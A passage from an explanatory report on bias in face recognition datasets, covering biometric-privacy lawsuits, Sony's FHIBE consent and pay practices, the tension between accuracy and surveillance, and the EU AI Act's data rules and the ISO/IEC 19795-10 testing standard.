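| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft | The company won in 2022 |
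| Amazon | The company won in 2022 |
| Google | The parties settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms |

None of these cases ended with a finding that a company had broken the law, but none established that using such a dataset is legal. The Illinois law applies only to events that happen mainly in Illinois. Microsoft won because its contractor and intern had downloaded the dataset in Washington and New York, and because other companies had collected the pictures and measured the faces. The judge did not have to decide whether obtaining those measurements without consent would be illegal in other circumstances, so a developer in Chicago could not count on the same result. A court also dismissed the Google case on location grounds in March 2024, but it let part of an amended complaint proceed that December, according to CADE Project's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial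 recognition dataset*.

The plaintiffs in the IBM case sought $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. For a dataset with 10,000 Illinois residents and one violation each, that would be $10 million to $50 million. Illinois is the only US state that gives people a comprehensive right to sue over biometric privacy themselves. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the biometric privacy law.

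A law like this gives companies a strong reason to ask for consent. But it also lets them reduce their legal risk by leaving people from Illinois out of their datasets, or by not testing for bias. Diversity in Faces was meant to reduce bias, so a company that never checked its software for bias would have had less reason to download it.

### Consent and pay in FHIBE

Sony built FHIBE, a dataset of images of nearly 2,000 people, to try to show that developers could test for bias without secretly using people's pictures. Xiang and colleagues compared it with 27 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate fairness. Most came from the web, directly or through other datasets, and only four mentioned consent. Their creators had withdrawn seven, usually without an explicit reason, though Xiang and colleagues link the withdrawals to growing criticism of web scraping. Newer datasets can still contain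 images from withdrawn ones, so withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily end the use of somebody's picture.

Consent for one purpose does not cover every other purpose. Dollar Street was one of the four datasets that mentioned consent. Its creators explained how they had obtained it, but they had not stated AI development as a purpose. Sony told participants in its consent forms how it would use and share their data, including biometric data. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible to maintain the dataset's size and variety.

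Sony also tried to protect people who had not signed up by using an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, then checking every picture by hand. Blurring only faces would have been simpler but could have left people identifiable by tattoos or birthmarks. Sony collected information about disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published only summary statistics. Besides the limits on training described earlier, users may not try to identify the people in the dataset.

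Sony asked its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. Median pay for the people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. That is generous by local standards, but the sums could be small. Where the minimum wage is 50 cents an hour, for example, a half-hour task paid at 12 times that rate would earn $3, less than the gift card Google's contractors offered. The more important difference from Google's contractors is that Sony told people what they were agreeing to and let them change their minds.

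High pay may make it harder for a poor person to refuse, and it may have encouraged the fraud described earlier. The right to withdraw is also limited, because removing a picture from the official dataset does not by itself erase copies that researchers have already downloaded. Still, FHIBE participants know that they are in the dataset and whom to ask, while the people in Diversity in Faces generally did not.

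### Better accuracy and surveillance

Even with full consent and good pay, a more varied dataset might harm the people it is supposed to help. If the police watch a minority group more closely than others, software that recognises its members more accurately makes the surveillance more effective. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, calls face recognition "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

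In 2019, Detroit's public housing authority cut down trees to give new security cameras a clear view of two buildings, according to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Technology in Public Housing Prompts Backlash* (2019). Whenever the authority filed a police report, the police could get the footage for use with face recognition software. Training that software on more varied faces would not have stopped the cameras from filming tenants around the clock.

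The main reply is that errors hurt people too. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, and errors also exclude people from useful services, as when an airport kiosk cannot find a traveller's face. Poor accuracy does not reliably protect a group from surveillance either, since the British police kept using their software after learning that it was biased.

The objection and the reply are partly about different errors. Reducing false matches protects people the police are not looking for, while reducing false non-matches helps the police find the person they are looking for, who may be a murderer or a peaceful protester. NIST links narrow training data mainly to false matches, so more varied data should do more to protect people from being misidentified than to help the police find their targets.

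This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the operator chooses the threshold. If the software makes fewer false matches, a police force can lower the threshold and find more of the people it is looking for without making more mistakes. Officials may also find it easier to justify more cameras once they can describe the software as fair. Whether better accuracy helps the group overall therefore depends on legal limits on searches.

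The objection is much weaker for medical diagnosis and accessibility. A patient with a suspicious mole wants the classifier to be right, and someone who cannot use their hands wants the eye tracker they type with to work. In police searches, the person in the picture usually has no choice and may be worse off if the software works. Someone can therefore consistently support collecting more pictures of skin disease on dark skin while opposing face recognition in the street.

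Some data can serve both kinds of purpose. Face scans collected to unlock a phone could also help train a police system, though close-ups of moles are of little use for finding someone in a crowd. Developers should therefore tell volunteers which uses they will allow and put the same limits in the dataset's licence, although the Microsoft case suggests that such limits are hard to enforce.

Collecting more pictures of a marginalised group is not always necessary, and Xiang and colleagues warn that it can add to the group's "hypervisibility". This is one reason they prefer the hairstyle remedy described earlier.

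### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes varied data a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, covering their training, validation and test data. Developers must keep track of where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against those biases.

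The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. Developers must also consider the place and setting of use, which in practice includes distribution shift. Photographs from one country's police stations might not be enough for a system meant for another country's railway stations.

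Article 10 sets no minimum number of people and does not require balanced data. That seems sensible, since including equal numbers of people from each group often doesn't produce equal error rates, but it leaves developers and regulators to argue about what "sufficiently representative" means.

The Act classifies many biometric systems and police uses as high-risk, along with AI in some medical devices. But a phone's face unlock is generally outside the biometric category, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Article 10 would therefore probably not apply to the system for which Google collected its scans.

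A developer who wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as a special category of data with extra protection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use the data only when strictly necessary and only if they meet six conditions:

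- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or gains access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
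- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a extends this permission to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI systems rather than develop them. They may rely on it only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

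The conditions protect the people in the data but make some good testing practices harder. A company relying on this permission could not send its ethnicity labels to an outside auditor, and might have to delete labels it would need to test the next version of its software. Ordinary privacy law still applies, so the permission does not allow developers to take whatever pictures they like from the web.

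The new law also postponed the main duties. As of December 2026, the dates are as follows.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias | Already in force, since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 10 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, including many in biometrics and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

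Developers can therefore already use sensitive data to prepare for Article 10, but do not yet have to comply with it. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A police force could use an old face recognition system for more than three years from now before Article 10 applied to it.

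### The ISO/IEC testing standard

EU lawmakers postponed these duties partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Biometric systems already have an international standard for measuring differences between demographic groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024. It covers how to test a system and report the results, including the single global threshold described earlier.

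The standard helps buyers compare products, but it does not set a maximum acceptable gap, and companies need not follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. A well-run test also cannot show that a developer has met Article 10, which also covers the origin of the training data. A face matcher could have equal error rates for every group even if nobody in its training images had agreed to their use.
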